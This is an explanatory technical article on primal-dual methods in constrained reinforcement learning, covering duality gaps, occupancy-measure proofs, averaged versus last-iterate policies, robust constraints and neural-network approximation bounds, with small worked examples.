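# Primal-dual guarantees in constrained reinforcement learning: duality gaps, averaged policies and the last iterate

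## What does a primal-dual method do, and what does its guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, for anything the designer wants to keep low, such as collisions or wear on a robot's joints. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost under a stated limit. For example, a network operator might maximise throughput while keeping connectivity above a target rate, and a developer might fine-tune a language model to be helpful while limiting harmful output.

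Primal-dual methods, also called Lagrangian methods, solve such problems by turning the limit into a penalty on cost and adjusting the size of the penalty during training. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), they dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning, where the agent learns without a model of its environment. Theorems also describe how good the result is and how closely it keeps to the limit.

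### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent picks actions according to a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode.

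Rewards far in the future usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γᵗ. The expected return of a policy is the discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over all the episodes it could produce:

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The expected cost C(π) has the same formula, with a cost c(s, a) in place of the reward. Adding a limit b gives the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference:

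maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) states the problem in this form, with a deep neural network as the policy. Theoretical papers, such as *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), often use a utility that must stay above a floor instead. Flipping the sign of the utility turns one form into the other.

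An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that never randomises. With a cost constraint, the optimal policy is in general stochastic, because it has to mix actions to bring its cost exactly to the limit.

### A limit on the average, not on each episode

C(π) is an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even if some episodes go far over the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. A policy has cost 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and cost 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit, but the cost in those 10 episodes is four times the limit.

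Trained policies can also meet a cost limit on average while far exceeding it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran policies for 100 episodes each on Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and compared the mean cost with the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. On one navigation task, policies trained with constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, below the limit of 25, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. These figures come from only three training runs. The policies also earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods, so even very cautious behaviour did not prevent high-cost episodes.

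This can happen without random dynamics. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained a simulated double pendulum whose starting position varied. The Lagrangian method they tested put performance first for some positions and safety first for others, and the average cost stayed within the limit. They compare this to a self-driving car that stays in its lane "on average", and argue for a stricter requirement, that the total cost stay under the limit with probability one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat that as a separate problem from the expected-cost version, and it needs different algorithms.

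Experiments also have to estimate expectations from a finite batch of episodes, because computing one exactly would take infinitely many, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method's safety guarantee holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but it still only bounds the expected cost.

### The Lagrangian, the dual function and the duality gap

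The expected-cost version is popular largely because cost and return have the same form, and so they add up. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ, also called the dual variable, is a non-negative number. The policy is the primal variable, hence the name "primal-dual". Each unit of cost above the limit lowers the score by λ, and each unit of unused allowance raises it by λ. For a fixed λ, the term λb is constant, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise L over policies by using r − λc as the reward, provided reward and cost share a discount factor.

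Picking λ by hand works badly, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. No simple relation connects the chosen weight to the cost of the resulting policy, so finding a good weight takes many full training runs. A designer usually knows the limit on the cost but not the right λ, and duality theory gives a way to find λ from the limit.

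The dual function D(λ) is the highest Lagrangian value that any policy can reach for a given λ:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

Write P⋆ for the best return of any policy that meets the constraint. For such a policy C(π) − b is zero or negative, so the penalty term is zero or a bonus, and L(π, λ) ≥ R(π). The maximum over all policies is at least as large again. Hence D(λ) ≥ P⋆ for every λ ≥ 0, a fact known as weak duality. Every multiplier gives an upper bound on what a compliant policy can earn. The tightest of these bounds is D⋆, the lowest value of D(λ), and the duality gap is the distance that remains:

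Δ = D⋆ − P⋆ ≥ 0

In principle, finding D⋆ is much easier than solving the original problem. Each policy contributes a straight line in λ, with height R(π) at λ = 0 and slope b − C(π), and D(λ) is the height of the highest line at λ. D is therefore convex, so gradient steps cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. It also has only as many variables as there are constraints, often just one, however large the policy is. But computing even one value of D means solving a reinforcement learning problem.

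If the gap is positive, even the best multiplier gives a bound that no policy meeting the constraints can reach, so solving the dual problem does not solve the constrained one. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero when rewards are bounded, every possible policy is available, and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy meets every constraint with some margin.

### The two-action example

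The smallest useful case has one state, one time step and two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, and action B has reward 0 and cost 0. Expected cost may be at most 0.4. A policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing A, and its expected reward and expected cost both equal p. The best policy within the limit is therefore p = 0.4, with expected reward P⋆ = 0.4.

The Lagrangian is

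L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.4) = (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ

When λ is below 1, the coefficient of p is positive, the maximum is at p = 1, and D(λ) = 1 − 0.6λ. When λ is above 1, the maximum is at p = 0 and D(λ) = 0.4λ. The two pieces meet at λ = 1:

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(λ) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

So the optimal multiplier is λ⋆ = 1, D⋆ = 0.4 = P⋆, and the duality gap is zero. Slater's condition holds because the policy p = 0 leaves 0.4 of the allowance unused. Ding and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier is at most the reward that such a policy gives up, divided by its unused allowance. Here that bound is (0.4 − 0)/0.4 = 1, which equals λ⋆.

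The example also shows that a single episode can exceed a limit on expected cost. The optimal policy picks A in four episodes out of ten, and each of those has cost 1, two and a half times the limit.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same problem as a test case, with the probability of the rewarded action capped at 0.3.

### The training loop

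A primal-dual method searches for the policy and the multiplier together. It starts from some policy and a multiplier λ₀, often zero, and repeats the following round:

1. Improve the policy on the reward r − λₜc, which gives a new policy πₜ₊₁.
2. Run πₜ₊₁ for a batch of episodes and average their costs, which gives an estimate of C(πₜ₊₁).
3. Move the multiplier in proportion to the violation, never letting it fall below zero: λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η (C(πₜ₊₁) − b)), where η is a step size.

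The multiplier rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Each update is a descent step on the dual function, whose slope at λ is b − C(π), where π is the policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ. In the two-action example, with λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.5, the best policy at the start is to always choose A. Its cost is 1, so the violation is 0.6 and the multiplier rises to 0.3. The penalised reward of A is now 0.7, still more than B's 0, so the next round also chooses A and raises the multiplier to 0.6.

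Versions of the loop differ mainly in how much they train the policy in each round. The algorithm that Paternain and colleagues analyse trains the policy almost to its optimum for the current λ before updating the multiplier. This takes a lot of computation, and the common alternative is a single policy update per round. They compared the two on a small grid world where an agent must cross one of two bridges, one of them unsafe. With exact maximisation, the measured gap effectively vanished. With one gradient step per round, it shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. Both agents learned to take the safe bridge.

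PPO-Lagrangian is a widely used deep-learning version. It improves the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each policy update small. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power-grid control, includes it as a baseline. Implementations differ from the textbook method in small ways. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which builds on the open-source OmniSafe library, updates the multiplier before the policy and uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, for the multiplier's step. The first step therefore depends only on the sign of the violation. With a limit of 25, measured costs of 26 and 200 would raise the multiplier by the same amount. Later steps depend on Adam's running averages.

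Two features of the loop matter for safety. The multiplier responds only to the mean cost, so two policies with the same mean produce the same update, even if one has rare episodes with very high cost. The multiplier also tends to lag. Convergence proofs have relied on updating it more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues observe that the policy can therefore break the limit for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

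### What the theorems cover

An iterate is the policy and multiplier held after one round of training. The last iterate is the policy held when training stops. A mixture policy keeps all T policies from training, draws one at random at the start of each episode, and follows it for the whole episode.

A typical theorem for a primal-dual method guarantees that, for any tolerance ε, after enough rounds the mixture of all the iterates earns at least P⋆ − ε and has an expected cost of at most b + ε. Such a guarantee usually requires two conditions. First, the duality gap must be zero, because the loop works on the dual problem and would otherwise target the wrong value. Second, the policy being evaluated must be the mixture, or equivalently the reward and cost must be averaged over all rounds, which is how Ding and colleagues measure both the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation.

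Suppose that training on the two-action example leaves ten stored policies, four that always choose A and six that always choose B. The mixture has expected cost 0.4 and meets the limit exactly, though four of its ten members have cost 1. If the operator draws a new policy for every episode, the long-run average cost is 0.4, the same as for the single policy p = 0.4. If the operator draws once and deploys that policy, there is a 40% chance that the system has cost 1 in every episode. Lu and colleagues point out that, in general, the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw, and any single policy may violate it significantly. Storage is also an obstacle, as *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes, because the mixture needs every policy from training. With deep networks, that means keeping every copy of the network.

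Practitioners therefore normally deploy the last network. A theorem about the mixture does not rule out that this policy is one of the bad ones, and Lu and colleagues report that the final policy of a primal-dual method tends to oscillate. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on the same navigation task, with a limit of 25, the final policies from the Lagrangian versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO had mean costs of 48, 47 and 55, so they exceeded the limit even on average. The tests cannot separate the possible causes. The policies were neural networks, training was only approximate, and the evaluation ran each policy's mean action instead of sampling from it, whereas the theorems describe stochastic policies.

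## Why is the duality gap zero when the problem is not convex?

The duality gap of a constrained MDP is zero because the problem becomes linear when its variables are occupancy measures instead of policies. The standard duality theorem, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reproduces, gives a zero gap if the problem minimises a convex function under convex constraints and some point satisfies every constraint strictly. To apply it directly to policies when maximising reward under a cost limit, the return must be concave in the policy and the expected cost convex in it. Constrained MDPs in general have neither property.

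### Why the return is not concave in the policy

A function is concave if its value halfway between two inputs is never below the average of its values at those inputs. The return can fail to be concave in the policy because action probabilities multiply along an episode.

Suppose an agent starts in the first of two rooms. In each room it either goes forward or leaves, and leaving ends the episode with no reward. Going forward from room 1 leads to room 2, and going forward from room 2 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that goes forward with probability q₁ in room 1 and q₂ in room 2 has an expected return of 0.9q₁q₂. A policy that always leaves gets 0, and one that always goes forward gets 0.9. The policy halfway between them goes forward with probability 1/2 in each room and gets 0.225, which is half the average of the other two returns, 0.45.

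The same multiplication makes the set of policies that meet the cost limit non-convex. Suppose that going forward from room 2 also costs 1, and that expected cost may be at most 0.1. A policy that goes forward only in room 1 has cost 0, and so does one that would go forward only in room 2, since it never gets there. The policy halfway between these two has cost 0.225, which breaks the limit. In their paper on natural policy gradients, Ding and colleagues use their own small constrained MDP to prove that both failures can occur.

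### The linear programme over occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares:

R(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)  and  C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a)

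Both are linear in ρ. All the curvature in the corridor example comes from the step that turns a policy into its occupancy measure.

Not every table of shares is the occupancy measure of some policy. The agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there, which gives one equation per state, known as a flow constraint:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). In the finite case, a non-negative table is an occupancy measure exactly when it satisfies these equations, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. Linear equations and inequalities describe a convex set, so any weighted average of two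 occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure.

To get a policy back from a table, divide each share by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

If a state's total occupancy is zero, the agent never reaches it, so the choice of action there does not matter. The resulting policy has exactly the occupancy measure it came from, because for a fixed policy the flow constraints form a system with one equation and one unknown per state, and this system has only one solution when γ is below 1.

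The corridor shows the difference between averaging policies and averaging occupancy measures. The table includes the time after an episode as one more state, with no reward.

| | Room 1, forward | Room 1, leave | Room 2, forward | Room 2, leave | Ended | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Always leave | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.45 |
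| Forward with probability 1/2 in both rooms | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.855 | 0.225 |

The averaged row gives a policy that goes forward with probability 0.05/0.1 = 1/2 in room 1 and 0.045/0.045 = 1 in room 2. The probability is 1 in room 2 because the only original policy that reaches that room always goes forward. The return is 0.9 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.45, exactly the average of the two original returns.

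With ρ as the variable, the constrained MDP is a linear programme: maximise Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)/(1 − γ) subject to Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a)/(1 − γ) ≤ b, the flow constraints, and ρ ≥ 0. This approach goes back to Vivek Borkar's 1988 work and Altman's book. With finitely many states and actions, the gap is zero because a linear programme has no duality gap if some point meets its constraints, even when Slater's condition fails.

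Solving this programme directly requires the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, which rules it out for a robot with camera input. Primal-dual methods search over policies instead. Ding and colleagues note that policy search scales to large state spaces and can estimate its gradients from simulated episodes.

With a cost limit, the best policy can depend on the start distribution μ in the flow constraints, whereas without one a single policy is optimal from every starting state. Ding and colleagues give a two-state example of this dependence in the last-iterate paper. In the left state, the agent can stay, with reward and utility 0, or move right, with reward 1 and utility −1. In the right state, every step brings reward 1 and utility 1. Total expected utility must not be negative, and γ is 1/4. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must never move.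 If two thirds do, it may move at once, because the utility from the other episodes makes up for the loss. If 7/9 do, the unique best policy moves with probability 1/2.

### The proof for general states and actions

Paternain and colleagues prove the result for compact sets of states and actions, such as joint angles and motor torques within fixed ranges. The linear programme then has infinitely many variables, so the theory of finite linear programmes is not enough to prove the result. Their Theorem 1 assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, and allows several constraints, each a lower bound on a utility. With a single cost limit, the proof is as follows.

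The central object is the perturbation function P(u), the highest return available when the limit is b + u instead of b. A positive u loosens the limit and a negative u tightens it. P(0) is P⋆, and P(u) is −∞ if no policy can comply. The perturbation function determines the dual function:

D(λ) = max over u of [ P(u) − λu ]

To see why, let u be the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds b, which is negative if the cost is below b. The policy's return is at most P(u), so its Lagrangian value is at most P(u) − λu. Conversely, a policy that achieves P(u) has cost at most b + u, so its Lagrangian value is at least P(u) − λu.

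On a graph of P against u, D(λ) is the height at u = 0 of the lowest line with slope λ that never falls below the curve. D⋆ is the smallest of these heights over all non-negative slopes. If the curve dips at u = 0, which a concave curve cannot do, D⋆ lies above the curve there, and the distance between them is the duality gap.

In the two-action example, P(u) rises in a straight line from 0 at u = −0.4 to 1 at u = 0.6 and then stays at 1. P(u) − λu is largest at u = 0.6 when λ is below 1 and at u = −0.4 when λ is above 1, which recovers the dual function, D(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.4λ. The example has no gap because at λ = 1 the line of slope λ lies along the rising part of the curve, which includes the point at u = 0.

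It remains to show that P is always concave. Take two values u₁ and u₂ and a weight α between 0 and 1. If no policy can comply at one of them, P is −∞ there and the inequality holds trivially. Otherwise, let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for u₁ and u₂, with occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so αρ₁ + (1 − α)ρ₂ is the occupancy measure of some policy π₃. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, and therefore

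R(π₃) = αP(u₁) + (1 − α)P(u₂)

C(π₃) ≤ b + αu₁ + (1 − α)u₂

The policy π₃ complies when the extra allowance is αu₁ + (1 − α)u₂, so the best return at that allowance is at least R(π₃):

P(αu₁ + (1 − α)u₂) ≥ αP(u₁) + (1 − α)P(u₂)

This is the definition of concavity. The last step uses a result from convex analysis that Paternain and colleagues cite as Fenchel–Moreau: if P is concave and Slater's condition holds, the gap is zero.

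The linearity step uses the assumption that rewards are bounded. The return is the expectation of an infinite discounted sum, and writing it as a weighted sum of occupancy shares means swapping the sum and the expectation. If rewards are at most r_max in magnitude, the discounted sum is at most r_max/(1 − γ) in magnitude, so the dominated convergence theorem allows the swap.

Slater's condition matters only in the Fenchel–Moreau step. If some policy has cost strictly below b, then P is finite for some negative u, so u = 0 lies in the interior of the range where P is finite. A concave curve has a touching line with a finite slope at any interior point, and the slope at u = 0 is the optimal multiplier λ⋆. At the edge of the range, the touching line may be vertical. If the limit in the two-action example were 0 instead of 0.4, only the policy that always picks B would comply, and D(λ) would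 be max(1 − λ, 0). The gap would still be zero, but every λ ≥ 1 would be optimal, so there would be no largest optimal multiplier.

The proof also assumes that best policies for u₁ and u₂ exist, which is true because the set of occupancy measures is compact. Convexity alone would not guarantee this. The economics survey gives the example of minimising e^(−x) over x ≥ 0, a convex problem with zero gap but no solution, because the value falls towards 0 as x grows and never reaches it.

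The policy π₃ has the same expected return and cost as a mixture policy that draws π₁ with probability α at the start of each episode and π₂ otherwise. Because the occupancy set is convex, one stationary policy, whose action probabilities in each state don't change over time, can match the expected return and cost of any such mixture. So in a small problem, one could average the occupancy measures of all the policies from training and compute a single policy with the same guarantee as the mixture. Ding and colleagues mention an earlier method with a guarantee of this type. With a deep network on a continuous state space, there is no table of occupancy measures to average.

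This argument requires the policy class to contain π₃. If the agent could use only the two deterministic policies in the two-action example, P⋆ would drop to 0 while D⋆ stayed at 0.4. A class of neural policies might not contain π₃ either.

### How large can the optimal multiplier be?

The slope of P at u = 0 is the rate at which the best return would rise if the limit were looser, which economists call a shadow price. In the survey's toy problem, which is to minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1, the optimal value is 1 and the optimal multiplier is 2. Tightening the constraint to x ≥ 1.01 raises the minimum to 1.0201, an increase of about 2 × 0.01.

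Slater's condition puts a ceiling on this price. Let π̄ be a policy that meets the limit with slack ξ = b − C(π̄) > 0. The dual function is at least the Lagrangian value of π̄, so for every λ

D(λ) ≥ R(π̄) + λξ

At λ⋆ the left side equals P⋆. Rearranging gives

λ⋆ ≤ (P⋆ − R(π̄)) / ξ

With rewards between 0 and 1, λ⋆ is therefore at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ), which does not depend on the unknown P⋆. For γ = 0.99 and a slack of ξ = 5, this bound is 20.

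Algorithms use this number to cap the multiplier, moving λ to the nearest point of [0, U] after each update. Convergence proofs need a bound on the penalised reward r − λc, which could grow without limit if λ were not capped. The cap leaves the solution unchanged if λ⋆ lies in the interval, but otherwise training converges to the wrong policy. With U = 0.5 in the two-action example, the dual function would fall only to 0.7, at λ = 0.5. The best response there is always to pick A, which has a cost of 1 against a limit of 0.4.

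Setting the cap U too high or too close to λ⋆ wastes computation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that its primal-dual algorithm reaches accuracy ε after T = (U²/ε²)(1 + 1/(U − λ⋆)²) rounds. For λ⋆ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 800 rounds with U = 2, about 40,000 with U = 20 and about 12,000 with U = 1.1. A designer therefore wants U clearly above λ⋆ but not far above it, and has to estimate the slack ξ to choose it. Small slack also makes the problem itself harder. When the final policy must meet the constraint exactly, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ξ², and the paper proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this rate.

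Ding and colleagues, in the natural-policy-gradient paper, set U to 2/((1 − γ)ξ), twice the ceiling. The extra factor matters for a different part of the proof. The analysis produces a bound on a combined quantity, the shortfall in return plus U times the violation:

(P⋆ − R(π)) + U · v ≤ δ

where v is the amount by which the cost of π exceeds the limit, or 0 if it complies. A small total does not at once mean that v is small, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than P⋆ and make the shortfall negative. The shadow price limits how much more: R(π) − P⋆ is at most λ⋆v. So (U − λ⋆)v ≤ δ, and if U is at least 2λ⋆, then v ≤ 2δ/U.

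In the two-action example, the policy that picks A half the time has a return of 0.5, a shortfall of −0.1 and a violation of 0.1. With U = 1 the total is 0, so the violation does not show up in it. With U = 2 the total is 0.1, and the bound on the violation is 0.1, its true size.

### Which other problems have a zero gap?

The proof uses only the facts that return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure and that the set of occupancy measures is convex. Several extensions keep both properties or weaken one.

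*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) covers objectives and constraints that are concave, but not necessarily linear, functions of the occupancy measure. The duality gap is still zero and the optimal multiplier is still bounded if Slater's condition holds and the set of achievable occupancy measures, together with its limit points, is convex.

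The zero-gap argument also covers some risk measures. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) replaces each reward r with t − (1/β) max(t − r, 0), where t is an adjustable threshold and β sets how heavily rewards below t count. For a fixed t, this is another bounded reward, so Theorem 1 of Paternain and colleagues applies. The theorem does not determine t, so an algorithm still has to search for it. The penalty also applies to single steps, so it controls bad steps but not bad episodes. Sootla and colleagues want the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a limit to be zero. That probability is not a sum of per-step terms, so the linearity argument does not apply to it.

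Problems without discounting, where only the long-run average reward per step matters, are harder. The start distribution drops out of the flow constraints, and a table of shares may no longer determine how the agent behaves. For example, suppose an agent starts in the first of two rooms and can either stay or move at each step. One policy stays in room 1 for ever, and another moves to room 2 at once and stays there. The midpoint of their occupancy measures has the agent spending half its time staying in each room and no time moving. No stationary policy can do that, because an agent that never moves never leaves room 1. The set of occupancy measures of stationary policies is therefore not convex.

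A policy that moves with a tiny probability in each room comes as close to this midpoint as one likes. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, generalise this argument to weakly communicating problems, in which some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The flow constraints still describe a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. Yu, Baek and Lee show that stationary policies reach all of it except some boundary points that are not corners. Because the interior is reachable, the constrained problem has the same optimal value as a linear programme over the whole polytope. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, and every corner is reachable, so the two problems also have the same dual function and the duality gap is zero.

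They do not need Slater's condition for this, only for the bound on the multiplier. Unlike in the discounted case, there may be no optimal stationary policy. If staying in room 1 earns reward 1 and the agent must spend at least half of its steps staying in room 2, stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to an average reward of 1/2, but none reaches it. For multichain problems, where a policy can leave the agent trapped in one of several separate parts of the state space, Yu and colleagues consider it unclear whether the gap is zero.

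### Worst-case constraints can open a gap

In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the designer does not know the transition probabilities exactly and wants the constraint to hold for the worst model in some set. The return and the constraint value are each defined as their lowest value over that set. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that the duality gap can then be positive.

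Their counterexample has two states. The agent starts in state 0, where each step earns reward 1. One action always keeps the agent there. The other keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it to state 1, from which it always returns to state 0 on the next step. State 1 gives no reward but provides 1 unit of utility, and the discounted total utility must be at least some threshold k. The designer knows only that p lies between p_low and p_high.

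The worst model for the reward is p_low, under which the agent leaves state 0 most often, while the worst for the utility is p_high, under which it leaves least often. Each policy therefore has two relevant occupancy measures, one for each model. If we average the occupancy measures of two policies under one model and read off a policy from the result, that policy's occupancy measure under the other model does not match the average there, so the mixing step of the proof fails. Ma and colleagues credit Arnob Ghosh with identifying this weak point in 2024 and add the explicit example.

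With κ = (1 − p_low)/(1 − p_high), their results give a gap of

D⋆ − P⋆ = κk / (1 + (κ − 1)(1 − γ)k) − κk · (1 + (1 − p_high)γ) / (1 + (1 − p_low)γ)

If p_low equals p_high, then κ = 1 and both terms equal k, so the gap is zero, as it should be without uncertainty.

The formula for this example is sound, but the numbers they print are wrong. They take γ = 0.5, p_low = 0.25, p_high = 0.75 and k = 1, and report a gap of 21/22. With these probabilities, no policy has a worst-case utility above 2/9, so none meets a threshold of 1. They also define the gap as P⋆ − D⋆, which cannot be positive by weak duality.

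With a threshold of k = 0.1, the example does have a duality gap. The best stationary policy takes the risky action with probability 8/19 and has a worst-case return of 1.727. The minimum of the dual function is 1.755, so the gap is 3/110, or about 0.027. This is less than 2% of the return and close to the largest gap that any threshold produces with these probabilities. More training or a larger network does not shrink the gap, because it is a property of the problem.

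In this example, the perturbation function, which gives the best return for each threshold k, is 2 − 3k/(1 + k). The gap arises because this function is convex, while the proof needs it to be concave. The lowest concave function above it is the straight line between its endpoints at k = 0 and k = 2/9, and the gap at each threshold is the vertical distance between the line and the curve.

The gap closes in this example if the agent draws its policy at random at the start of each episode. Suppose it follows "always take the safe action" in 55% of episodes and "always take the risky action" in the other 45%. Its worst-case utility is 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, which meets the threshold, and its worst-case return is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.4545 = 1.755, the dual optimum. Ma and colleagues note that Zhengfei Zhang and co-authors proved strong duality for robust problems in 2024 by allowing this kind of draw.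 A single stationary policy can always replace the draw in the ordinary discounted problem but not in the robust one, where a guarantee for a mixture policy may therefore be for a return that no single stationary policy meeting the threshold can reach.

Ma and colleagues point out that a positive gap does not prove that primal-dual training will fail, but they still propose a method without Lagrange multipliers. It raises the worst-case utility when a constraint is broken, otherwise raises the return, and stores the best compliant policy it finds. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, this method earned more reward within the limit than a robust primal-dual baseline. Its convergence theorem includes an error that grows with the size of the set of models. The first version of the paper missed this error, which came to light through reviewers' comments.

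## What happens to the zero gap when the policy is a neural network?

When the policy is a neural network, the duality gap is no longer guaranteed to be zero, because the network may be unable to represent the averaged policy that the zero-gap proof relies on. Paternain and colleagues prove that if the network is flexible enough, its dual value is close to the best return that any policy can earn within the constraints. The best return that the network itself can earn within those constraints may be much lower.

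θ denotes the network's weights, P_θ is the best return of any network policy that meets the cost limit, and D_θ is the lowest value of the dual function when its maximum is taken over network policies only. P⋆ remains the best return over all policies that meet the limit.

### Theorem 2 and its constants

The theorem measures flexibility by a number ε. A parametrisation is ε-universal if for every policy π there is a setting of the weights with

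max over s of Σₐ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never choose the same action. In the two-action example, a network that can only produce probabilities of A between 0.05 and 0.95 is 0.1-universal, because its closest match to the hardest policies, p = 0 and p = 1, is off by 0.05 on each action.

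Suppose the reward is at most B₀ in magnitude, the cost is at most B, and Slater's condition holds. For a single cost limit, Theorem 2 is then

P⋆ ≥ D_θ ≥ P⋆ − (B₀ + λ_ε B) · ε/(1 − γ)

Here λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for the problem over all policies, with the limit tightened from b to b − Bε/(1 − γ). With several constraints, the sum of the multipliers replaces λ_ε.

The left inequality holds because network policies are a subset of all policies, so restricting the maximum to them can only lower the dual function at each λ. For the right inequality, the proof replaces the policy that maximises the Lagrangian at a given λ with the nearest network policy. This lowers the Lagrangian by at most (B₀ + λB) times the distance between the two occupancy measures. The part of this loss that grows with λ has the same effect on the dual function as lowering b, which is why the tighter limit appears.

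Lemma 1 of the paper bounds the distance between the occupancy measures. An error in the policy could build up over an episode, because a wrong action leads to different states later. At each step, the network's action choice adds at most ε to the distance between the two distributions over state-action pairs, and the environment's transitions cannot increase it. After t steps the distance is at most (t + 1)ε, and the discounted average of these bounds is ε/(1 − γ).

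### The printed bound is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)

Lemma 1 is about shares of time, which add up to 1. The return is 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted sum of those shares, so an error of ε/(1 − γ) in the shares can change the return by B₀ε/(1 − γ)². Paternain and colleagues include the factor 1/(1 − γ) when they write the problem as a linear programme, but leave it out later in the proof, when they write the difference between two Lagrangian values as a sum over shares.

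A small example shows that the omission matters. An agent earns reward 1 for each step in its starting state, where it can either stay or leave permanently for a state with reward 0. The best policy always stays. Suppose every available policy leaves with probability at least 0.005 per step, as happens if the agent has to pick one of its two actions at random 1% of the time. This class is 0.01-universal. Every policy also meets the cost limit with plenty of room, so the multipliers are zero and D_θ is the highest return in the class.

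| γ | Best return, all policies | Best return, restricted class | Loss | Bound with 1/(1 − γ) | Bound with 1/(1 − γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.57 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66.9 | 33.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 166.8 | 833.2 | 10 | 10,000 |

For γ = 0.99, the theorem as printed implies that D_θ is at least 99, but its true value is 66.9. Lemma 1 still holds, because the occupancy measures of the two best policies are 0.67 apart and the lemma allows a distance of up to 1.

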